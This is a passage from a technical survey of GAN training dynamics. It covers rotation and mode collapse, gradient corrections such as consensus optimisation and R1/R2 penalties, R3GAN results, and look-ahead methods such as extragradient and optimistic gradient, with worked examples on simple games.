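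Mode hopping and mode collapse look the same at any single point in training, since in both cases the generator produces only a few of the clusters. To tell them apart, one has to follow the run and see whether the missing clusters come and go. Metz and colleagues found missing variety without hopping in a standard image GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Ordinary training was stable, and the samples looked about as good as those from unrolled versions. For each of 1,280 training images, they then searched for the noise vector with which each GAN best reproduced it. Of four versions, the one with no unrolling gave the closest match for 0.63% of the images and the one with ten unrolling steps for 61%.

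Network size is another cause. On a data set with 1,000 clusters, each a combination of three digits, a GAN with a very small discriminator covered about 31, and one with a discriminator twice as wide covered 628. Ten unrolling steps raised these numbers to 327 and 817. Metz and colleagues report that reasonably sized networks covered all 1,000 without unrolling.

*GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge* (2022) discusses two further causes. The first is the order of play. The generator should do well against the discriminator's best response, but alternating updates may instead find the generator's best response to a given discriminator, which is again a single point. The second is how the generator learns. Each update in effect chooses a better position for each generated point, then fits the network to those positions by squared error. The fit requires the network to map each noise vector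 to its own target, although only the overall distribution matters, and this mismatch alone can make training diverge. Removing rotation would not necessarily fix either problem.

### Measuring rotation in trained GANs

Until 2019, the evidence for rotation came mostly from theory and toy problems. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) looked for it in GANs trained on images in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their main tool, the path-angle, requires only gradients. They draw a straight line from the random starting parameters to the trained GAN's best-performing parameters and extend it slightly past them. At points along the line, they compute the cosine of the angle between the line and the game vector field.

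If the end point only attracts, the field points along the line in opposite directions on either side of the end point, so the cosine abruptly changes sign. If the field only rotates, it is perpendicular to the line and the cosine is close to zero, except for a bump near the end point. The bump appears because training never stops exactly at the stationary point. The line therefore passes slightly to one side of the stationary point, where the rotating field runs parallel to the line. A mixture of attraction and rotation gives both a sign change and a bump.

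Berard and colleagues trained both WGAN-GP, a WGAN with a gradient penalty, and the original GAN with the non-saturating loss. They used a one-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians, the MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 as data. The bump appeared in every case, and the game Jacobian had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the cosine also changed sign, so these games combine rotation with attraction.

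The eigenvalues of the original GAN clustered near the imaginary axis, while those of WGAN-GP spread towards values that indicate stronger attraction. The Dirac-GAN would suggest the opposite, since Mescheder and colleagues found that WGAN-GP fails to converge on it. This toy example shows how rotation arises but is a poor guide to which method works best on images.

Berard and colleagues also examined the curvature of each player's own loss at the end points. The generator was always at a saddle point, where its loss curves downwards in some directions, and for the original GAN on CIFAR-10 the discriminator was too. The generator could have lowered its loss by moving while the discriminator stayed fixed, so these points were not local Nash equilibria, but they still gave good images. Most appeared to be stationary points that the other player's reactions kept stable, as in the small zero-sum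 example of the previous section. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a rotating saddle, which stays at the centre if the saddle turns fast enough.

The evidence that training ends at saddles is stronger than the evidence that those points are stable. Finding every eigenvalue of a large network takes too much computation, so they computed only the largest. A single clearly negative curvature rules out a local Nash equilibrium, but showing that a point is stable requires all the eigenvalues. Some of the end points also had eigenvalues that made them unstable.

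Later measurements also show a mixture of rotation and attraction. *Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* (2021) describes GANs as having both purely real and purely imaginary eigenvalues, so the players conflict in some directions and hardly interfere in others. *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) tracked a GAN's eigenvalues through training and found that their sizes differed by orders of magnitude and grew over time, while their angles spread out. The balance between rotation and attraction therefore changes during a run, and a measurement at the end may not describe earlier training.

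### Rotation or step size

Berard and colleagues argue that rotation is part of why GANs are hard to train, but their experiments didn't test this directly. They show rotation around the end points of successful runs. The closest they come to a causal test is an experiment on a two-Gaussian mixture, where ordinary gradient descent stayed unstable while extragradient, a method designed to cope with rotation, became stable.

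In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2020) attribute the instability to the discrete training steps instead. If training followed the continuous path exactly, its speed of convergence near an equilibrium would depend only on the real parts of the eigenvalues, however fast the rotation. In their toy game, the eigenvalues are about 0.05 ± i. After 200 ordinary simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.2, the distance from the equilibrium grows roughly sevenfold. Heun's method, which averages the gradients at the start and end of a trial step, shrinks the distance to about a seventh over the same number of steps, almost exactly as the continuous path would.

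They then trained image GANs with fourth-order Runge–Kutta, a more accurate method from the same family. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance on CIFAR-10 for one network design. This score compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Adam is the adaptive optimiser that most GANs use, and spectral normalisation limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input.

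| Training method | Best score | Score after 1 million updates |
|---|---|---|
| Runge–Kutta | 11.85 | 12.50 |
| Runge–Kutta with Adam | 12.11 | 20.32 |
| Spectral normalisation | 15.97 | 23.98 |

Only Runge–Kutta stayed close to its best score, while the other two got much worse as training continued. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, Runge–Kutta reached 26.16, compared with 37.05 for spectral normalisation.

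This is good evidence that accurate steps help, but it doesn't show that rotation is harmless. Qin and colleagues also needed to add a penalty on the size of the generator's gradient to the discriminator's loss. In the xy game, with the generator controlling x, that gradient is y, so the penalty pulls the discriminator towards the equilibrium. Their method therefore changes the game as well as the accuracy of the steps. When they increased the penalty, the gap between ordinary steps and Heun's method narrowed.

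The rotation and step-size explanations also overlap, because rotation lowers the largest step size that still converges. Reducing either one can therefore remove the instability. *Towards a Better Understanding and Regularization of GAN Training Dynamics* (2018) adds that eigenvalues of very different sizes make convergence slow even when all of them are real.

Researchers still disagree about whether GANs can be games with no attraction to the equilibrium, in which even perfect steps would circle forever. Qin and colleagues argue that neural GANs are never like this, because the discriminator's loss on real data doesn't depend on the generator and adds its own curvature. In the Dirac-GAN, that part of the loss is the constant f(0), so it adds no curvature. An image GAN is closer to the Dirac-GAN if its discriminator can change its slope off the data surface without changing its scores on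 the surface.

### Whether GANs need an equilibrium, or have one

In the original theory, a generator facing the best possible discriminator lowers the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If training had to lower such a divergence at every step, any circling would be a failure. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, tested whether it must, using data on one line and a generator that starts on a parallel line. The two distributions don't overlap, so the divergence stays at its maximum and gives no useful gradient. A GAN with the non-saturating loss nevertheless moved its output onto the data. Fedus and colleagues conclude that training can take many routes to equilibrium, though they still assume it ends at a Nash equilibrium.

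Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, also question whether GAN training has an equilibrium to reach. One exists when the generator can reproduce the data exactly, but the techniques that stabilise modern GANs often prevent an exact match. In one dimension, their counterexample uses normally distributed data with a standard deviation above 1. The generator can shift its noise freely but can't spread it beyond a standard deviation of 1. The closest match is centred on the data and has the largest spread allowed. Since the real data are still more spread out, the best discriminator rates points further from the centre as more likely to be real. The generator can then do better by shifting its output away from the centre, so this pair isn't an equilibrium, and Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that no other pair is.

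An imperfect match doesn't always have this effect. They show that the Wasserstein versions of the game do have an equilibrium if the generator is instead forced to spread its output too widely.

They also trained three standard GANs on MNIST and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator updates each. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 updates. In all six cases the generator's loss fell rapidly while its images deteriorated badly, which would not happen at a local Nash equilibrium. The test doesn't distinguish a settled run from one that is still moving, because the generator could lower its loss in both cases. Berard and colleagues' measurements help distinguish them, because they found small gradients for both players at points that were not local Nash equilibria.

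As an alternative, Farnia and Ozdaglar propose the proximal equilibrium. It evaluates the generator against a discriminator that has already improved its response, with a penalty on how much the discriminator's function has changed. This resembles unrolling, which also evaluates the generator by the discriminator's reaction. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) describes how the size of the penalty determines the kind of equilibrium. A very large penalty holds the discriminator in place and recovers the Nash equilibrium. With no penalty, the discriminator responds optimally to every generator, as in a game where the generator commits first.

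## Corrections that change the gradient: consensus optimisation, symplectic adjustment and gradient penalties

In the xy game, gradient play circles because neither player's loss has any curvature in that player's own parameter, so nothing pulls play towards the equilibrium. Researchers have therefore tried adding such a pull to the gradients. Consensus optimisation and symplectic gradient adjustment do this for differentiable games in general, and both need second derivatives that involve all the players' parameters. Image GANs mostly use gradient penalties, which are specific to GANs and change only the discriminator's loss.

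### Consensus optimisation

At a stationary point the game vector field v is zero, so H = ½‖v‖² is as low as it can be. Gradient descent on H alone therefore looks like a way to find stationary points. In *The Numerics of GANs*, Mescheder and colleagues report that it worked badly in practice. It can end at an unstable stationary point, or get stuck where H has a local minimum above zero. Their method, consensus optimisation, keeps the ordinary gradients and adds descent on H with a weight γ:

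x ← x − h(v + γJᵀv)

Here x stands for all the players' parameters together, and Jᵀv is the gradient of H. The update is the same as gradient play in a new game where every player adds γH to its own loss. The players then share the goal of making H small, which explains the name.

In the xy game v is (y, −x) and Jᵀv works out as (x, y). That vector points straight away from the equilibrium, so subtracting it pulls play inwards:

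x_new = (1 − hγ)x − hy  and  y_new = (1 − hγ)y + hx

Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √((1 − hγ)² + h²). With h = 0.1 and γ = 1, this factor is about 0.906, so the distance shrinks by about 9% a step and halves in seven steps. Ordinary simultaneous steps of the same size increase it by 0.5%. If the weight is too large, such as γ = 20, each step overshoots the equilibrium by so much that play diverges again.

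The same thing happens near equilibria of larger games. At a stationary point, the Jacobian of the corrected field is J + γJᵀJ. For any direction u,

uᵀ(J + γJᵀJ)u = uᵀSu + γ‖Ju‖²

At a local Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, uᵀSu is never negative. The added term is positive unless Ju = 0, so if J is invertible, every eigenvalue of the corrected Jacobian has a positive real part and nearby play converges to the equilibrium. Mescheder and colleagues have their players maximise, which reverses the signs, so in their diagrams the correction moves the eigenvalues left, away from the imaginary axis. Invertibility is a strong assumption for neural networks, because many parameter settings usually produce the same function.

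Mescheder and colleagues also prove that a large enough γ makes the imaginary parts of the eigenvalues as small as one likes relative to the real parts, which allows much larger steps. Without the correction, halving the distance to the equilibrium of 0.05x² + 5xy − 0.05y² takes about 3,500 simultaneous steps. With γ = 0.1, the eigenvalues change from 0.1 ± 5i to 2.6 ± 5i. Steps up to 0.16 then converge, and the best step size halves the distance in about six steps.

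Mescheder and colleagues first tried consensus optimisation on the ring of eight clusters, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. Both networks had four hidden layers of 16 units. The researchers trained them for 20,000 steps with γ = 10 and a learning rate of 0.0001, using RMSProp, an optimiser that scales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients. The generator converged smoothly to all eight clusters, whereas under ordinary training it had kept jumping from one to another.

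For CIFAR-10, they used consensus optimisation to train DCGAN, a standard convolutional design, without batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using the statistics of each batch of images. Ordinary training of this design tends to fail without it. They compared this with alternating gradient steps on a version that kept batch normalisation, using the inception score, which rewards images that are both recognisable and varied. Consensus optimisation scored slightly higher with three convolutional layers and far higher with four. The two networks' losses also stayed almost constant during training instead of fluctuating. The convergence proof doesn't explain this, since it only covers the neighbourhood of an equilibrium.

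Consensus optimisation struggled with the original DCGAN architecture, which includes batch normalisation. Mescheder and colleagues did manage to train this architecture by using the extra term only in the discriminator's loss, but this variant usually did worse on other architectures. The method also became less stable in deeper networks. They attribute this to gradients that differ greatly in size between layers, which a single weight γ can't balance. Even the two CIFAR-10 networks needed different weights, 0.1 for three layers and 10 for four.

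Computing the gradient of H also makes each update slower, because H is itself built from gradients and the update has to differentiate through the backward pass of both networks. Danisetty, Mylaram and Kumar (2023), in *Adaptive Consensus Optimization Method for GANs*, found that consensus optimisation took about twice as long on CIFAR-10 as their own variant. Their variant leaves out the mixed derivatives, which measure how one player's gradient changes when the other player moves, and keeps only each player's own curvature. In the xy game that curvature is zero, so the variant reduces to ordinary gradient play and would not stop the rotation. Danisetty and colleagues nevertheless report that its inception scores are at least as good as those of methods that include the mixed terms. If this result holds, the benefit of such corrections on images may come partly from something other than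 damping rotation.

### How consensus optimisation can find a maximum

H is zero at every stationary point, so descent on H doesn't distinguish between a minimum of a loss and a maximum. Letcher and colleagues illustrate this problem with a game in which both players share one loss. If that loss is −(x² + y²), it has a maximum at the origin and no minimum. Gradient play rightly moves outwards, multiplying the distance from the origin by 1.2 at each step when h = 0.1.

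For this loss, v = (−2x, −2y) and Jᵀv = (4x, 4y). With γ = 1, the corrected field is (2x, 2y), which points opposite to v. Each step now multiplies the distance from the origin by 0.8, and both players converge to the point where their shared loss is highest. With very small steps, this happens for any γ above ½. In general, the threshold is one divided by the curvature of the maximum, so a smaller γ is enough to stabilise a sharper maximum by mistake. Mescheder and colleagues had warned that a high weight can make unstable stationary points stable and lead to poor solutions.

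The correction can also slow down training when it does lead to a minimum. If a shared loss has curvature 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, setting γ = 1 changes these to 110 and 0.11, which raises their ratio from 100 to 1,000. The steep direction then requires smaller steps, so progress in the shallow direction takes many more of them.

### Symplectic gradient adjustment

Both problems come from the symmetric part of the Jacobian, which describes ordinary minimisation and needs no correction for rotation. Letcher and colleagues therefore use only the antisymmetric part A. Their symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA) replaces v with

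v + λAᵀv

where λ sets the strength of the correction. In a game with one shared loss, or any other potential game, A is zero and SGA is plain gradient descent. In a Hamiltonian game A is the whole Jacobian, so SGA coincides with consensus optimisation. In the xy game it gives the same inward pull of 9% a step. The added vector is always perpendicular to v, so it turns the direction of travel without opposing it.

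Gemp and Mahadevan independently discovered the same correction in 2018 and called it "crossing-the-curl". Letcher and colleagues acknowledge that Gemp and Mahadevan obtained stronger results for a narrower case, Wasserstein GANs with a linear generator and a quadratic discriminator.

SGA can still converge to a bad point if a weak push away from it combines with strong rotation. Suppose one player chooses x to minimise −0.05x² − xy, and the other chooses y to minimise −0.05y² + xy. At the origin, each player's loss is at a maximum in its own parameter, and gradient play slowly spirals outwards. With λ = 1, the adjustment adds an inward pull much stronger than this outward push, so play spirals in to the origin.

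To prevent this, Letcher and colleagues choose the sign of λ at each step. It is the sign of

(v · ∇H) × (Aᵀv · ∇H)

The factor v · ∇H is positive when gradient play lowers H, as it does near a stable point, and negative when gradient play raises H. The factor Aᵀv · ∇H is positive when the adjustment, taken with a positive λ, would lower H. In the example just given, gradient play raises H while the adjustment would lower it, so the product is negative. This makes λ negative, and the adjustment speeds up the escape. In the xy game, the product is always zero because gradient play leaves H unchanged. The published algorithm keeps λ positive there by adding a small positive number to a scaled version of the product before taking the sign.

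Networks have so many parameters that A is too large to write out in full. But Aᵀv is half the difference between Jᵀv and Jv, and software can compute each of these products directly. Computing both takes about two extra backward passes per update.

Letcher and colleagues tested SGA on a GAN learning 16 Gaussian clusters arranged in a 4 × 4 grid. Both networks had six layers of 384 units, and the researchers chose each method's learning rate from the results after 8,000 steps. Ordinary simultaneous training collapsed onto a few clusters and later shifted between them. SGA converged to all 16, slightly faster with the sign rule than without it. Consensus optimisation did about as well, so its attraction to maxima caused no visible harm in this test.

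Another experiment tested for a subtler failure. The data came from a single 75-dimensional Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction, so there were no separate clusters to miss. An ordinary GAN learned the spread in one direction and almost ignored the other 74. With SGA, the generator's variances in all 75 directions lay between 0.6 and 1.5.

These experiments use synthetic data and small networks, so they are weak evidence about image GANs. Letcher and colleagues think SGA is unlikely to be the best approach. They point out that second derivatives are hard to estimate in reinforcement learning, which makes gradient-only methods more attractive there.

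### Penalising the slope of the discriminator

The Dirac-GAN suggests a simpler correction, since its generator overshoots the data because the discriminator still has a slope there. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder and colleagues penalise that slope directly. They propose two versions, either of which the discriminator adds to its loss:

R1 = (c/2) × average of ‖∇D(x)‖² over real data

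R2 = (c/2) × average of ‖∇D(x)‖² over generated data

The weight c sets the penalty's strength. The gradient ∇D(x) measures how the discriminator's score changes when the input changes, for example when a pixel of an image gets brighter. It differs from the gradient that training normally uses, which is taken with respect to the parameters. Researchers call these penalties zero-centred because they are lowest when ∇D(x) is zero.

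In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator's score is ψx, so its slope is ψ everywhere and both penalties equal cψ²/2. The generator's parameter θ still changes at the rate −ψf′(ψθ), but the discriminator's now changes at the rate θf′(ψθ) − cψ. The squared distance from the equilibrium, θ² + ψ², is constant without a penalty but now falls at the rate 2cψ². The penalty is strongest as the generator reaches the data, because the discriminator's slope is steepest then.

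Near the equilibrium the eigenvalues are c/2 ± √(c²/4 − f′(0)²), where f′(0) = ½ for the original GAN loss. With c = 0.1, the parameters still rotate around the equilibrium, but their distance from it halves in about 14 units of time, or a little over one turn. With c = 1, both eigenvalues are ½ and the rotation disappears. Raising c further slows convergence. At c = 10, one eigenvalue is only 0.025 and halving the distance takes about 28 units of time, because the penalty keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator gets very little gradient from it.

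For images that lie on a thin surface, R1 likewise penalises any slope in the discriminator at right angles to that surface. Mescheder and colleagues prove that with either penalty, simultaneous and alternating steps both converge if training starts close enough to the equilibrium and the steps are small enough. Their theorem assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from them. Unlike Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem, it doesn't require the generator to cover the same region as the data throughout.

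The WGAN-GP penalty also acts on the discriminator's slope, but pushes the size of that slope towards 1. The discriminator then keeps a slope even when the generator is perfect, so WGAN-GP does not converge on the Dirac-GAN. Consensus optimisation does converge there, but R1 is simpler because its second derivatives involve only the discriminator.

On four two-dimensional data sets, each tested with six network designs, training with R1 or R2 came slightly closer to the true distribution than unpenalised training or WGAN-GP. The difference was larger on images. Mescheder and colleagues trained one GAN on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet and another on celebrity faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels. Unpenalised training quickly collapsed to a few kinds of image, while training with R1 stayed stable. R1 later became part of StyleGAN, a widely used family of image GANs.

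### R3GAN

R1 and R2 address rotation, but a GAN that settles may still leave out part of the data. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, combine both penalties with a loss meant to prevent such omissions. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator scores each sample separately, so the generator can succeed by moving all its output just past a single boundary between real and fake. The relativistic pairing loss instead compares each generated sample with a real one:

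L = average of f(D(G(z)) − D(x))

As before, the generator lowers L and the discriminator raises it. Earlier work showed that this loss has no local minima at which the generator omits part of the data. That result is about the shape of the loss, so it doesn't show that gradient steps will reach a good solution.

Huang and colleagues prove that training with the new loss may not converge. In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator's score at the real data point is always 0, so the new loss is f(ψθ). This differs from the original loss only by a constant, so the gradients are identical and the parameters still circle the equilibrium at a fixed distance. Adding an R1 or R2 gradient penalty makes the equilibrium attracting, and Huang and colleagues extend the earlier convergence theorem to the new loss with either penalty.

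They then trained small networks on the data set of 1,000 three-digit combinations. The table shows how many combinations each version produced and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its output and a uniform distribution. The divergence is zero when all combinations appear equally often.

| Loss | Combinations produced | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic with R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
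| Ordinary with R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic with R1 only | training diverged | – |
| Ordinary with R1 only | training diverged | – |

R1 alone failed, and changing its weight between 0.1 and 100 did not help the relativistic version. R1 is sufficient according to the theorem, but the theorem assumes that training starts near the equilibrium, and an untrained generator is far from it. Real and generated samples are then far apart, so flattening the discriminator around real data has little effect on its slope around generated data. In the failed runs, that slope exploded. The table also shows that stable training does not guarantee full coverage, since the penalties kept training stable but the generator recovered every combination only when the relativistic loss was used as well.

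Huang and colleagues built a full image model, R3GAN, by changing StyleGAN2 in stages. They tracked the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better, on 256 × 256 pixel face photographs from the FFHQ dataset. StyleGAN2 scored 7.52 after a fixed amount of training. Removing its special features while keeping R1 raised the FID to 12.46. The new loss with both penalties lowered it to 11.65, and modernising the networks lowered it to 7.05.

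The loss therefore accounts for only about 15% of the improvement over the stripped-down model. Huang and colleagues argue that its stability allowed them to modernise the networks. That is plausible, but the sequence doesn't test it, because no step in it pairs the modern networks with the old loss. They also turned off momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and used a small learning rate and no normalisation layers. In their experience, going against any of these choices often makes training fail.

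After longer training with tuned settings, R3GAN compared well with models available at the time. The table gives the FID of each model. For the diffusion models, which build an image gradually out of noise, it also gives the number of network passes per image, whereas a GAN needs one.

| Data set | R3GAN | Best other GAN listed | Best diffusion model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, 256 × 256 | 2.75 | 3.78 | 4.98 (200 passes) |
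| FFHQ, 64 × 64 | 1.95 | 2.52 | 2.39 (79 passes) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.42 | 2.48 (35 passes) |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.09 | 4.06 | 2.23 (79 passes) |

The table omits GANs whose discriminators include a network already trained on ImageNet. One of them, StyleGAN-XL, scores better than R3GAN on three of these data sets, including ImageNet, where its FID is 1.52. But FID also relies on a network trained on ImageNet, which favours such models, and the advantage doesn't show up in studies with human viewers.

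R3GAN covered slightly less of ImageNet's variety than many diffusion models, with a recall of 0.59 against about 0.63. Huang and colleagues had not yet tried it on ImageNet at higher resolutions or on text-to-image generation.

### Adversarial training in 2026

Adversarial losses remain useful where speed matters, for example to reduce the number of passes a diffusion model needs. In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, an early diffusion model takes 1,000 passes and scores 3.21, while a hybrid called a denoising diffusion GAN takes four and scores 3.75.

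Audio is another case, where speech systems often end with a vocoder, a network that turns a compact description of a sound's frequencies into a waveform. A GAN can do this in one pass. Lee and Choi (2026), in *RAF*, report that vocoders commonly use older losses without a zero-centred penalty and seldom use the relativistic loss with one. Vocoder training evidently works without these corrections, probably because the generator also minimises the difference between its output and the recording it should reproduce. This gives the generator's loss some curvature that doesn't depend on the discriminator, which helps draw it towards a good solution.

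Lee and Choi's method pairs real and generated speech, trains the discriminator to predict how much worse the generated version sounds, and applies the R1 and R2 gradient penalties on every seventh step. They trained the same vocoder for 200,000 steps with and without the penalties. With them, PESQ, which measures how closely the signal matches the original, rose from 3.32 to 3.49, and a predicted listener rating on a five-point scale rose from 3.45 to 3.52. When they trained on shorter stretches of audio, the penalties again improved PESQ but barely changed the predicted rating. The penalties help modestly in this setting, where training doesn't collapse without them.

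Lee and Choi's complete method took 9.4 days to train, compared with 5.9 days with the usual loss. The penalties explain only part of the difference, because the method also uses longer stretches of audio and two large pretrained speech models.

In *LiveBand*, Pasini, Nistal and colleagues (2026) use the R3GAN loss to train a system that listens to musicians and generates an accompaniment in real time. They apply a penalty on every eighth step, alternating between real and generated music, and multiply it by eight to make up for the skipped steps. Training took about a week on a single consumer graphics card.

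The main change Pasini and colleagues make is to adjust the weight of the penalty during training, since its best value varies widely between tasks. They track how much higher the discriminator scores real music than generated music on average. They raise the weight by a fixed amount when this gap exceeds a target of 1, which means the discriminator has become too strong, and lower it when the gap falls below the target. The Dirac-GAN shows why both adjustments matter, since too small a weight leaves the players rotating and too large a weight leaves the generator with almost no gradient to follow.

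## Corrections that look ahead or average: extragradient and optimism

Unlike consensus optimisation and gradient penalties, which add terms to the losses, extragradient and related methods change only how the players use their gradients. They need no second derivatives, and they converge in the xy game, where ordinary gradient play circles the equilibrium or moves away from it.

### Extragradient

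Extragradient, which Korpelevich published in 1976, computes the gradients twice per update. With w for all the players' parameters together and v for the game vector field, an update goes as follows:

1. Take an ordinary trial step to w′ = w − h v(w).
2. Compute the gradients at w′, go back to w, and step from there: w ← w − h v(w′).

In the xy game, the trial step leads from (x, y) to (x − hy, y + hx), a little further round the circle. An ordinary step follows the tangent at the starting point and so lands outside the circle. At the trial point the direction of gradient play has turned by about h radians, and a step that way from the starting point cuts inside the circle. Written out, the update is

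x_new = x − hy − h²x  and  y_new = y + hx − h²y

This is the ordinary step plus a pull towards the equilibrium of h² times the distance from it. About half of the pull cancels the outward drift of ordinary steps, and the rest moves the players closer to the equilibrium. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) shows that each update multiplies the squared distance by 1 − h² + h⁴. With h = 0.1, the distance shrinks by 0.5% per update and is about 0.7% of its starting value after 1,000 updates. Ordinary simultaneous steps of the same size increase it 145-fold over the same number of updates. The distance shrinks fastest, by 13% per update, at a step size of about 0.71, and the method does not converge at step sizes of 1 or more.

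Heun's method, which Qin and colleagues tested, averages the same two gradients, so it makes half of extragradient's correction. That is enough to cancel almost all of the outward drift. With h = 0.1, the distance grows by only about 1% over 1,000 steps. Extragradient converges because its error at each step points inwards, and the net pull per unit of time is proportional to h. With infinitely small steps, both extragradient and gradient play would circle.

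In other games, the gradients at the trial point are approximately v − hJv, where J is the game Jacobian, while consensus optimisation uses v + γJᵀv. In a Hamiltonian game Jᵀ = −J, so the two agree if γ = h. They differ when players share a loss. For the shared loss −(x² + y²), consensus optimisation could converge to the maximum, but extragradient with h = 0.1 moves away from it, multiplying the distance by 1.24 per update, compared with 1.2 for gradient descent.

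The gain is large when rotation is strong and attraction is weak. In the game 0.05x² + 5xy − 0.05y², simultaneous steps need about 3,500 updates to halve the distance to the equilibrium. Extragradient with h = 0.14 needs about four updates, each with twice as many gradient evaluations.

Strong rotation can make extragradient, like symplectic gradient adjustment, converge to a bad point. In the game with losses −0.05x² − xy and −0.05y² + xy, extragradient with h = 0.1 spirals away from the origin, as gradient play does. With h = 0.3, its inward pull is stronger than the outward push, and play converges to the origin.

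### Optimistic gradient

The optimistic gradient method gets a similar effect from one gradient computation per update, by reusing the previous gradient:

w_new = w − 2h v(w) + h v(w_previous)

An equivalent form is w − h[v(w) + (v(w) − v(w_previous))]. The term in square brackets forecasts the next gradient by adding the last change in the gradient to its current value, and the players step along this forecast. The forecast is accurate if the opponent also moves in small, regular steps.

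In the xy game with h below ½, each update eventually multiplies the squared distance by (1 + √(1 − 4h²))/2. With h = 0.1, the distance after 1,000 updates is about 0.6% of its starting value. This is slightly less than with extragradient, and it takes half as many gradient computations.

Peng, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Training GANs with Centripetal Acceleration*, reach nearly the same rule by analogy with circular motion. An object moving steadily round a circle accelerates towards the centre, and acceleration is the change in velocity. In a game that only rotates, the difference between two successive gradients corresponds to this acceleration, so adding it to the step bends the path inwards. Their rule gives this difference its own weight, and setting that weight equal to the step size gives the optimistic method. They also show that in Hamiltonian games their rule approximates consensus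 optimisation without computing the Jacobian.

Researchers found the method several times. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, credits Popov with proposing it in 1980 and proving that it converges, and adds that few people knew of this result. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, brought the method to GANs from research on repeated games. Their theorem for bilinear games guarantees only that the last iterate ends up near an equilibrium, at a distance that shrinks with the step size. *Interaction Matters* (2018) strengthened this to exponentially fast convergence with a fixed step size for bilinear games whose interaction matrix is square and invertible.

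### Averaging, negative momentum and Lookahead

Parameter averaging leaves training unchanged and returns the average of the parameters. After t steps, the uniform average is

w̄ ← w̄ + (w − w̄)/t

GAN practitioners often use an exponential average instead, w̄ ← βw̄ + (1 − β)w, which gradually reduces the weight of parameters from early in training. Gidel and colleagues set β to 0.9999.

Averaging works on the xy game if the players alternate, because the positions around the orbit cancel. With h = 0.1, the uniform average after 1,000 steps is at most about 2% as far from the equilibrium as the starting point. If the players step simultaneously, the orbit grows so fast that recent positions dominate the average, which ends up about 1.4 times as far from the equilibrium as the starting point. Averaging has no such guarantee for neural networks, even when the orbit stays bounded, because averaging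 the parameters of two good networks need not give a good network.

Momentum normally adds part of the previous step to the current one, which speeds up ordinary training. Negative momentum subtracts part of it:

x_new = x − h × (gradient for x) + β(x − x_previous),  with β < 0

The second player updates y in the same way, but reacts to x_new. Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026), in *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, write that the idea came from a trend towards lower momentum values in GAN training. With β = −½ and h = 0.1, the distance in the xy game shrinks by about 0.15% per step. That is slower than extragradient with the same step size, but each step needs only one gradient per player. The players must take turns, because with simultaneous updates no momentum value makes the xy game converge.

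Lookahead, originally a method for ordinary training, takes k ordinary steps from w to a point w_k and then goes part of the way back:

w ← w + α(w_k − w),  with α between 0 and 1

In the xy game, this cuts across the circle. With h = 0.1, α = ½ and k = 5, each round of five simultaneous steps shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by about 2%. With k = 31, the players go about halfway around the circle before returning to the midpoint, which leaves them at 9% of their starting distance. With k = 63, they complete a full turn, and the distance grows by 18%. The best k therefore depends on how fast the game rotates, and large games usually rotate at many speeds at once.

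### Guarantees for convex-concave games

Most of the theory covers convex-concave games. These are zero-sum games in which one player chooses x to minimize f(x, y) and the other chooses y to maximize it. With y fixed, f never curves downwards in x, and with x fixed, it never curves upwards in y. Every stationary point is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Bilinear games are convex-concave, but GANs built from neural networks generally are not.

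Guarantees for the average over a run usually bound the combined exploitability of the two players, while guarantees for the last iterate often bound the length of the game vector field, which is zero at equilibrium. After T updates, extragradient with a fixed step size gives a bound proportional to 1/T for the average and 1/√T for the last iterate. Halving the bound therefore takes twice as many updates for the average and four times as many for the last iterate.

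The slower rate is consistent with the exponential convergence on the xy game because it covers all bilinear games at once. In the game axy, where a is the strength of the interaction, the field's length after T small steps is roughly a exp(−h²a²T/2) times the starting distance. For any particular a, this falls exponentially with T, but more slowly the weaker the interaction. For a given T, the length is greatest when a = 1/(h√T), where it is about 0.6/(h√T) times the starting distance.

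In *Accelerating Min-Max Optimization via Power-Law Stepsizes*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) make the last iterate converge faster by varying the step size. Most of their steps are short, but occasional long ones make progress where the interaction is weak. If the trial step and the actual step have the same length, the bound for bilinear games improves to nearly 1/T^(2/3), and they prove that no such schedule does appreciably better. If the lengths differ, the bound improves to nearly 1/T. Anchoring, which pulls every update slightly towards the starting point, had already reached 1/T in convex-concave games, which is the best possible rate for methods that use only gradients.

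Some steps can even be negative. Wu and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Shugart and Altschuler, who make plain gradient play converge at the rate 1/T in several settings, including bilinear games. Their step sizes vary over time, differ between the players and periodically turn negative. The xy game shows how this can work. Let the first player take a step of size h and the second a step of size −h, so that the second moves against its own interest. Then reverse the signs:

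x₁ = x − hy,  y₁ = y − hx

x₂ = x₁ + hy₁ = (1 − h²)x,  y₂ = y₁ + hx₁ = (1 − h²)y

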